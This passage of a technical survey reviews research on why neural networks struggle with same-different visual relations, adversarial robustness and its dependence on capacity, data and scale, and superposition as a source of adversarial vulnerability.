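The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) consists of 23 problems drawn with simple closed curves. Some ask whether two curves are identical, and others ask about arrangement, such as whether the largest of three curves lies between the other two. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on each problem and kept the best result. Accuracy was uniformly lower on sameness problems than on arrangement problems. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* independently confirms this difference. In the hardest problem, one shape is a mirror image of the other. The best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples, whereas people had learned the rule from about six.

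Network size made little difference on the arrangement problems, but larger networks did significantly better on the sameness problems, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked capacity. However, the curves in the pictures also differed from problem to problem, so Ricci and colleagues made a second set of pictures that could be labelled by either kind of rule. Each picture showed small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background. Under one rule, the label depended on whether any two patterns were identical, and under the other, on whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other.

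They trained a network from scratch on 20 million pictures, ten times for each setting. It quickly approached 100% accuracy on arrangement in every run. On sameness, accuracy either stayed at chance for a while and then jumped, as with parity, or never left chance. With pictures more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs failed. Enlarging the patterns made no difference, although it greatly increases the number of possible patterns.

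Ricci and colleagues infer that the network learned filters that subtract one region of the picture from another. Each filter works for only one relative position of two patterns, and larger pictures allow more positions, so they conclude that the number of arrangements exceeds the network's capacity. But a network with twice as many filters and four times as many units in its later layers failed to learn in more runs, although it was generally more accurate when it did learn. A wider network can represent everything the narrower one can, so the extra failures suggest that optimisation difficulty determines whether learning starts at all. Capacity may still limit the final accuracy.

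Pretraining removed most of the difficulty. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached high accuracy on every SVRT problem with 28,000 training pictures. With only 1,000, problems about sameness were again harder than problems about arrangement. They object to comparing these training set sizes with the six examples that people need, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the test.

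A network can score highly without learning the intended rule. In another experiment, Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It scored 99.95%, but fell almost to chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines. A network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels still reached nearly 90%, because the training pictures contained a local clue. Similarly, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Puebla and Bowers found in 2022 that convolutional networks were good at judging whether objects were the same or different in pictures like those they had trained on, but much worse with other kinds of pictures.

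Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, tested this kind of transfer with four types of object: random closed curves ("squiggles"), handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each training set had 6,400 pictures, and the test pictures showed new objects. Starting from random weights, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer both did no better than chance on squiggles. Starting from the weights of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, they reached 97.7% and 99.6% accuracy respectively. The table shows the CLIP transformer's accuracy on each type of object.

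| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

When trained on squiggles, the network could compare only shapes, and the rule it learned worked for every type of object. Training on coloured shapes or photographs let it compare colour or texture instead, which did not help with squiggles. The CLIP transformers also scored 80% to 90% on rendered three-dimensional objects, where two images of the same object differ pixel by pixel. The result is not fully reliable, since one of the five runs trained on squiggles generalised much less well.

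The networks with random starting weights had enough capacity, because the same architectures succeeded from other starting weights. But 6,400 pictures may have been too few to learn the rule from scratch. The failures with 20 million pictures are therefore better evidence of optimisation difficulty.

CLIP pretraining seems to supply the feature itself. Linear probes on the transformer's frozen activations could already tell same from different with 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the type of object. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest this may be due to the variety or number of CLIP's 400 million training images, or to captions with words such as "same" and "two of". Their experiments do not separate these possible causes.

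Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, still have trouble with many visual relations. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that, relative to people, they do worse at comparing line lengths and circle sizes, or at handling overlapping objects, than at recognising objects. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested sixteen models on recognising an arrangement of objects from another viewpoint. In four of the five versions of the test, they answered 25.5% of trials correctly, about what they would get by guessing among four options. When the objects had shape but no colour, they answered 12.9% correctly. The models scored far below people in every version.

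*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) attributes such gaps to a weakness in serial processing, which means examining the parts of a picture one after another. It is unclear whether these failures reflect optimisation difficulty, because the models' training data may seldom have required the relations. The CLIP networks, by contrast, had thousands of labelled examples of sameness.

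### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A network can also pass any ordinary test of a rule without having learned the rule exactly. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first released as "Adversarial Spheres", used inputs of 500 numbers, treated as points in a 500-dimensional space. Every point in one class lies at distance 1 from the origin, and every point in the other lies at distance 1.3. To classify a point, one squares the numbers, adds them and checks whether the total is 1 or 1.69.

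Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres each point lay on. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. They then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, which leaves the true class unchanged. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

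To find out what a network learns in place of the exact rule, they trained a simpler one whose hidden units square their inputs. Its output is equivalent to

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z values are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network is right everywhere if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.69 = 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, they all did. After training on a million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million random ones, but most of its coefficients were outside the range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number).

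The errors in the coefficients cancel at random points. Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, all of which are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, so its weighted sum is about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The network misclassifies the point if the sum exceeds 1, which happens for fewer than one random point in 10¹⁴. But an attacker can shift squared length into the group with the larger coefficients. The sum reaches 1 when that group has 75% of the squared length, which requires moving the point by only 0.26.

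When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from weights that classified every point correctly, further training lowered the average loss but brought back adversarial errors within 1,000 steps. The average loss can evidently fall even as the network starts making errors, so the problem lies partly in the objective and not only in gradient descent's failure to find the exact rule. The amount of data also matters, since 50 million points were enough for the network with squared units. Architecture plays a part too, because the ReLU network still made errors with the same amount of data.

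Gilmer and colleagues also prove that any classifier that makes errors on a small constant fraction of the inner sphere has errors close to most of its points. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a small region of errors around a pole extends almost to the typical point. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

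Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Reducing the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. Three very different architectures came close to this limit.

It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. On the spheres, a tiny rate of ordinary errors is enough to explain the adversarial ones. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* contrasts this with the account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which gradient descent is too good at finding predictive patterns, whereas on the spheres it seems too crude to get the boundary exactly right. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) offers some support for the idea that gradient descent is too crude. In its experiments on the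 spheres, a method that links nearby points builds a nearly perfect, robust classifier from a modest amount of data, while robust training of standard networks becomes extremely difficult in high dimensions. However, the method uses distances between points, so the rule is nearly built into it.

The two accounts also overlap. A sum with uneven coefficients predicts the class almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse its prediction, so it fits the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. It is also just an inexact copy of the point's length, so Nakkiran's objection that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart applies.

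For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues found that geometry does not rule out a classifier much more robust to adversarial examples than a real convolutional network with about the same error rate. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. The spheres leave far less room to keep errors away from typical points because they extend equally along all 500 directions, whereas digits vary mostly along a few. The theorem therefore does not explain why classifiers of real images are vulnerable, but the sphere experiment does show that near-perfect accuracy is poor evidence that a network has learned the exact rule.

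### What made the rules learnable

Making the networks larger did not solve any of these problems. Beyond some point, it no longer sped up learning on sparse parity, and it made complete failure on sameness more common. On the spheres, the distance to the nearest errors was about the same for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters as for much simpler networks with the same error rate. With more data, only the architecture designed for the rule learned it exactly. Pretraining was far more effective for sameness, raising accuracy from chance to almost 100%.

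Changing how the network receives the picture could help as much. In further experiments, Ricci's team gave each pattern its own input channel, and the difficulty with sameness disappeared. *SpatialSim* describes a similar improvement from a Siamese network, which takes each shape as a separate input. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* reports that another method solved many of the SVRT sameness problems from just 20 training pictures. That method first converted each picture to its Fourier amplitude spectrum, in which repeated shapes leave a regular pattern.

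In each of these cases, as with the labelled slopes, the experimenters had already done part of the work of finding the rule. Separating the patterns shows the network what to compare, and the spectrum comes close to making the comparison. For parities over many bits, such help requires knowing which bits matter, which the gradient fails to reveal.

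## Adversarial training in small and large networks

Network size matters much more in adversarial training than it did for parity or sameness, and small networks can fail to learn anything. Adversarial training is therefore the most direct test of whether limited capacity keeps networks from using robust features.

### Wider networks under attack

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained networks of different widths against an attack that alters an image in many small steps, trimming the total change to a fixed limit after each one. For handwritten digits, the limit was 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 further units. Each larger network doubled the numbers of the one before.

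With ordinary training, small networks could learn to classify unaltered digits accurately, but with adversarial training they gave the same answer for every picture. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimate from the published chart that accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million.

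Under adversarial training, a weak network may do best by giving the same answer for every picture. If it assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 whatever the attacker does. A network that classifies unaltered digits almost perfectly has a higher loss under attack, ln 100 ≈ 4.6, if the attacker can always push the probability of the right digit down to 1%. Adversarial training therefore favours the constant answer until the network can withstand the attack on a fair share of pictures.

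For CIFAR-10, Mądry's team compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. Each colour value could change by up to 8/255.

| Training | Width | Unaltered | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Ten times | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against a one-step attack | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Against a one-step attack | Ten times | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
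| Against a seven-step attack | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Against a seven-step attack | Ten times | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the last two rows, the wider network was 7.9 points more accurate than the narrower one on unaltered photographs but only 2.1 points more accurate under the strongest attack. The extra capacity mostly recovered ordinary accuracy that the narrower network had lost.

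The networks trained against a one-step attack classified attacked photographs more accurately than unaltered ones, but a 20-step attack fooled them every time. The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and its perturbations vary so little that a network can learn to identify the label from them. These networks had learned another faint pattern instead of relying more on the visible object.

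### Why a robust boundary can be more complex

Suppose a classifier has to separate two dogs, at the points (0, 0) and (4, 0) on a plane, from a cat at (2, 0.5). A horizontal line at height 0.25 does this. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, each animal can be anywhere in a square with sides of length 1. The dogs' squares reach up to height 0.5, and the cat's square reaches down to height 0.

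The three squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists. But a straight line that passes above both dogs' squares must also be above 0.5 in the middle, where it cuts through the cat's square. A robust boundary has to dip below the cat's square and rise again on the other side. Mądry and colleagues use a similar picture to argue that robust classification needs more capacity than accurate classification.

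The argument gives a reason why a robust network might need to be larger, but it doesn't establish whether the smallest digit networks were too small. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests this more directly. With ordinary training, its smallest MNIST network reached 98.25% accuracy on unaltered digits and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, it scored 11.35% on both attacked and unaltered digits, which is exactly the score it would get by labelling every digit in the test set a one. Adversarial training succeeded only when the network was at least four times as wide.

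Ye and colleagues then trained the four-times-wider network adversarially while pushing the weights of its least important filters towards zero, and removed those filters. The resulting network was as small as the one that had failed, but it correctly classified 96.22% of unaltered digits and 89.41% of attacked ones. A network of this size can therefore represent a robust classifier, although Ye and colleagues describe the smallest network as lacking the capacity for robustness. Adversarial training doesn't find such a classifier when it starts from a small network, even with starting weights taken from the large one. The collapse is therefore due to optimisation difficulty, and the extra width is needed only during training.

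The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that pruning lowered robustness in some experiments and raised it in others, and that skipping retraining after pruning greatly reduced robustness.

### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting training data smoothly can take far more parameters than just fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. If this constant is small, an attacker who changes the input slightly can't change the output much.

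Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. If each input has d dimensions, a smooth fit takes about n × d. For a network with p parameters, the theorem gives

Lipschitz constant ≥ about (ε/σ) × √(n × d / p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and ε is how far the network's average squared error on the training data falls below σ². With only 1% of n × d parameters, the lower limit is ten times as high as with all of them.

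The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits them more closely than a perfect predictor of the noise-free part would.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs, as it does on a sphere in many dimensions.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change to them has a limited effect on the output.

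Suppose n random inputs get random labels of +1 or −1. Under the first two assumptions, a single function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant, so it can't often be close to both values, and the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−n × d / L²). Under the third assumption, a network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − n × d / L²), which is tiny unless p is at least n × d / L². *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to inputs that do not satisfy the isoperimetry assumption.

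About n × d parameters are also enough, because one can place a smooth bump at each of the n training inputs, using d numbers for the input's position and one for its label.

For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. But neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the theorem holds for this smaller "effective dimension", and cite estimates of just over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10's effective dimension were also 40, n × d would be only 2 million.

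"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its theorem with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion it calls highly speculative. The theorem implies that a robust network needs roughly n × d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the effective dimension of the data. For MNIST, an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives 1 to 10 million parameters, while the experiments suggest 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet, the paper assumes an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000 and predicts 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than in the networks that had been trained robustly by then. With the cited estimate of 40, the prediction falls to about 560 million, which is within the range of existing networks.

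The figure of 154 million parameters also depends on the formula's constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) derives an explicit version in which the right-hand side is divided by 512. With the remaining constants set to 1, this version rules out a Lipschitz constant below 1 on CIFAR-10 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. The 154 million figure therefore illustrates how the requirement grows with the data, but it is not a proven minimum.

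Even if the threshold were known exactly, passing it would not make a network robust. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent finds a smooth fit, or whether that fit classifies new pictures correctly. For example, the function made of bumps fits every training example smoothly but outputs zero for any picture far from all of them. The theorem also does not explain why Ye and colleagues' small network failed, because it sets the same limit for the pruned network of the same size, which succeeded.

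### Learning robust features takes more data

A network with enough capacity to represent a robust classifier may still have too little training data to learn one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes whose inputs follow bell curves.

For example, suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of +1 for dogs and −1 for cats and a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees one labelled dog and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. A new dog then scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

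Most of each weight is noise, however, and an attacker can exploit the noise as easily as the signal. Changing every coordinate by 0.5 in the worst direction lowers the score by about 20,000, so the classifier is almost always wrong. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier is almost always right. The classifier has 10,000 weights in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the additional examples.

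In the general result, one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as the square root of the input dimension. This holds for every learning algorithm, so a larger network would not reduce the number of examples needed.

The same study suggests that a shortage of data limited the wide network on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the network correctly classified essentially all the training photographs under attack. On test photographs, it was correct for only 47% under attack and about 87% without an attack. The network evidently had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training photographs robustly, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new photographs.

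On MNIST, the gap in robustness between training and test pictures was small. Schmidt and colleagues explain the difference with a second model, in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many examples to become robust, but one that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value needs only one, because rounding removes the perturbation. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so a similar step helps. Adding this step to a network gave nearly the best known robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

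### Scaling up

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far larger networks and more data can go. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, made by generators that had learned from CIFAR-10. They then fitted the formula

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

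where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With good images, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make both the network and the dataset about three times as large.

The formula suggested that the previous best network, with 267 million weights and 70.69% accuracy under attack, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%. Adding capacity was therefore evidently not the best way to improve the earlier network.

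Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered test photographs and 73.71% of those attacked with AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues had used. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this network first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the standard public ranking. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the ranking for the same budget all date from 2024 or earlier, which also suggests slow progress. Size may help even less in other fields. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

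With unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. This extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computation of any run in the study, so the exact ceiling is uncertain.

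To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Their accuracy was about 64%, roughly 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but it relies on that assumption and on three raters who knew the purpose of the study.

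Bartoldson and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to label the images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters, or one confident person, named the original class. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and some clearly showed an object of the wrong class. So for about 7% of the test set, the usual assumption that a perturbation within the budget leaves the visible object unchanged is wrong.

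The remaining 1,902 errors (72% of the total) were on images in which people could still recognise the object. On these images, the network made too little use of visible features that had survived the attack.

### Do robust networks use more visible features?

A network can become robust by learning more of the visible features or by no longer using fragile ones. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) examines what kind of information robust networks encode by adjusting the pixels of a source picture until the network's activations match those for a different, target picture. The adjusted picture comes to look like the target when the network was adversarially trained, but often still looks more like the source when the network is an ordinary one.

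Faint changes to an image can make an ordinary network produce the activations of a quite different object, whereas a robust network produces them only when the visible content changes. This result shows that visible content largely determines a robust network's activations. It does not show how many visible features the network encodes, because a network that only discarded its fragile features might pass the test equally well.

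Ordinary and robust networks differ less in their early layers. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's activations, relative to the typical distance between its activations for two different pictures. By this measure, the first few layers of ordinary AlexNet and VGG networks were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Ordinary training can produce fairly robust early features, and much of the fragility appears to arise in later layers.

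The robust MNIST network is a clear case of giving up features. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters only set every pixel below some brightness to zero, much like the rounding step in Schmidt's model. An ordinary network of the same design used all its filters. Building such filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, did not stop the attack from fooling it on every test picture.

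Adversarial examples also transfer less between robust networks. Perturbations made for one ordinary wide ResNet fooled a second copy on every CIFAR-10 photograph, but when both copies had been trained adversarially, the second still classified 64.2% of the perturbed photographs correctly. If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues suggest, adversarial training must have removed many of them. Keeping fewer features in superposition could also reduce transfer.

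Some evidence suggests that scale also adds robust features. The wide network of 2017 correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs and 45.8% of attacked ones. The best network of 2024 reached 93.7% and 73.7% under the same limit on perturbation size, despite facing stronger attacks. Discarding more of the fragile features would not by itself explain why accuracy rose on both kinds of photograph. The larger network, which was trained on far more data, probably learned robust features that the earlier one missed, though these may not be the features people use.

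Attacks outside the training budget give reason to doubt that they are. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry's network dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 0.3 used in training. A brightness threshold fails in the same way, because it blocks perturbations completely until they are large enough to cross it. MNIST is an extreme case, though, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn the whole picture grey, which even a person couldn't classify. The network also kept good accuracy against attacks it had not been trained on, which limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel.

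Broader tests are less favourable to adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the MultiRobustBench benchmark tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and their worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Adversarial training also did not make networks use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, or make them more sensitive to shape on the newer test of shape and texture.

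## Networks with more features than dimensions

A small network's accuracy does not show which features it left out for lack of room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks so simple that their weights show how they store every feature.

### Dropped, shared or given a dimension

The input x to one of these networks is a list of n feature values. A weight matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the same matrix then expands it again:

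h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i among the m numbers, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the sum over all features of

I_i × (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Many features of photographs are probably sparse in this sense, since few pictures contain a wheel or a floppy ear.

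When the features were never zero, the network gave perpendicular directions to the m most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were sparser, it also stored some of the others in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones only at high sparsity. A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

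The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active (non-zero) with probability p. If the network drops one, the best it can do is output that feature's average value, and the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both, then h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is active, the sign of h shows which one, and the ReLU recovers it exactly. Errors occur only when both are active, and without biases the expected squared error is p²/3. Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7. For features that are active 10% of the time, dropping one gives an error of 0.031 and storing both gives 0.003. For features that are always active, the errors are 0.083 and 0.333.

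Features that tend to occur together, such as an animal's fur and ears, are harder to store in this way because they interfere more often. Elhage and colleagues found that the networks tended to make such features perpendicular. When there were too few dimensions for that, a network could use one direction to store the sum of two features and drop the difference between them. It would then record that fur and ears were present, but not how strongly each appeared.

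These arrangements have the lowest loss, but gradient descent did not always find them. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best result. Optimisation can affect how well even a network this small stores a feature.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, apply the word "capacity" to single features. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

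C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and a dropped feature has 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

As in economics, the best allocation gives all partly represented features the same marginal benefit, which here is the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would improve the network. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this shared level at a capacity of 1, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at a capacity of 0.

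Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, with weights v_i that measure their importance. The solution depends on the kurtosis k, which is the average fourth power of a feature after rescaling it to mean zero and variance one. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and sparse features have more. For k above 3, the capacity is

C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3),

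with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The constant λ makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The table applies the result to four features in two dimensions. A kurtosis of 11 corresponds to a feature that is active about 16% of the time, with values spread evenly around zero.

| Importance | Capacity at k = 11 | Capacity at k below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
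| 0.7 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

When features are sparse, the network keeps the third feature but still drops the fourth. In both toy models, a feature's importance depends on how much it affects the loss, not on how visible it is. A clearly visible cue could be among the first that a classifier drops if other cues already supplied most of the same information. But if visible features are sparse, a network short of dimensions will often store them in shared directions instead of dropping them.

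### A hundred small overlaps

Features that share dimensions are easier to attack. To read out a feature, the network weights the inputs by one row of WᵀW. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects the readout. With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can also change the readout by altering the other features.

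Suppose a target direction overlaps each of 100 others by 0.1 (the dot product of the two unit vectors is 0.1 or −0.1). Moving one of the other features by 0.05 changes the target's readout by only 0.005. An attacker who moves all 100 by 0.05 and chooses the signs so that the effects add up raises the readout by 0.5. With random signs the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.005 = 0.05. A bias of −0.2 would suppress the random interference but only reduce the attacker's from 0.5 to 0.3.

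These overlaps can arise when a network fits 101 features into 100 dimensions. Suppose the first 100 features have perpendicular directions, and the direction of the last one, the target feature, is at equal angles to all of them. Setting each of the first 100 features to 0.05 produces the same activations as setting the target feature to 0.5, so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

Interference helps the attacker more when the perturbation budget limits the change to each feature than when it limits the perturbation's overall size. If no feature may move by more than 0.05, the attacker can raise the readout by 0.05 without interference and by 0.55 with it. If the overall size is limited to 0.5, the attacker can raise the readout by 0.5 either by moving the target alone by 0.5 or by moving 100 other features by 0.05 each. The best combination of the two raises it by 0.71, which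 doubles the squared error compared with moving the target alone. The target's capacity in this example is 1/2, so the squared error grows in inverse proportion to capacity.

Elhage and colleagues found a similar relation in trained networks. When they limited the overall size of the perturbation to 10% of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. They were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition causes, since other good explanations exist.

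### Testing the link in both directions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability or merely rises with it. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active, from 10% of the time to always. Features that were active less often led to more features per dimension, and networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to a one-step gradient attack, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs.

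They then varied robustness and measured superposition. After adversarial training on an equal mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs, networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity. In one pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary network had twice the average interference of the robust one. The robust networks were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would predict, so how the features are arranged probably matters too.

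The first test has a weakness because changing the sparsity changes the inputs as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and give an attacker fewer routes to the output. A more serious alternative explanation is that a network with more features gives an attacker more features to alter, whether or not those features interfere.

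In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. With toy data, an experimenter can change superposition by setting how often each feature is active. They could not do this with a ResNet-18, because nobody has a complete list of the features in photographs. Instead, they varied robustness by comparing networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with adversarial budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

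Superposition in these networks also cannot be measured directly, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and is trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis allowed 8, 16 or 32 directions per vector. The more robust the ResNet-18, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activations, as one would expect if the network's features interfered less with one another.

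There is at least one other explanation for this, though they could think of none. Adversarial training could make a network discard fragile features, leaving activations that vary mainly along a few directions. Such activations are easier to reconstruct whatever the angles between the features.

Many-step attacks also activated more of the autoencoders' features. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary photograph activated 126 features on average, compared with 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after a many-step attack. The attacker may be exploiting interference, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs might also need more features to describe any unfamiliar input.

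*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers a possible way to run the missing test, because a penalty on large weights changed the degree of superposition in its toy models. Applying the penalty to an image classifier would not isolate the effect of superposition, though, because the penalty can also make the network discard redundant features, as Zhang and Bottou found.

### More classes than dimensions

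Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier in which they could control crowding. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and computes k logits from them. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the correct class after every perturbation, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's prediction but not the correct class.

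When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tested. The network had learned perpendicular directions, so a perturbation could change its answer only by also changing the correct answer. With a fixed number of dimensions, accuracy under attack fell as the number of classes grew.

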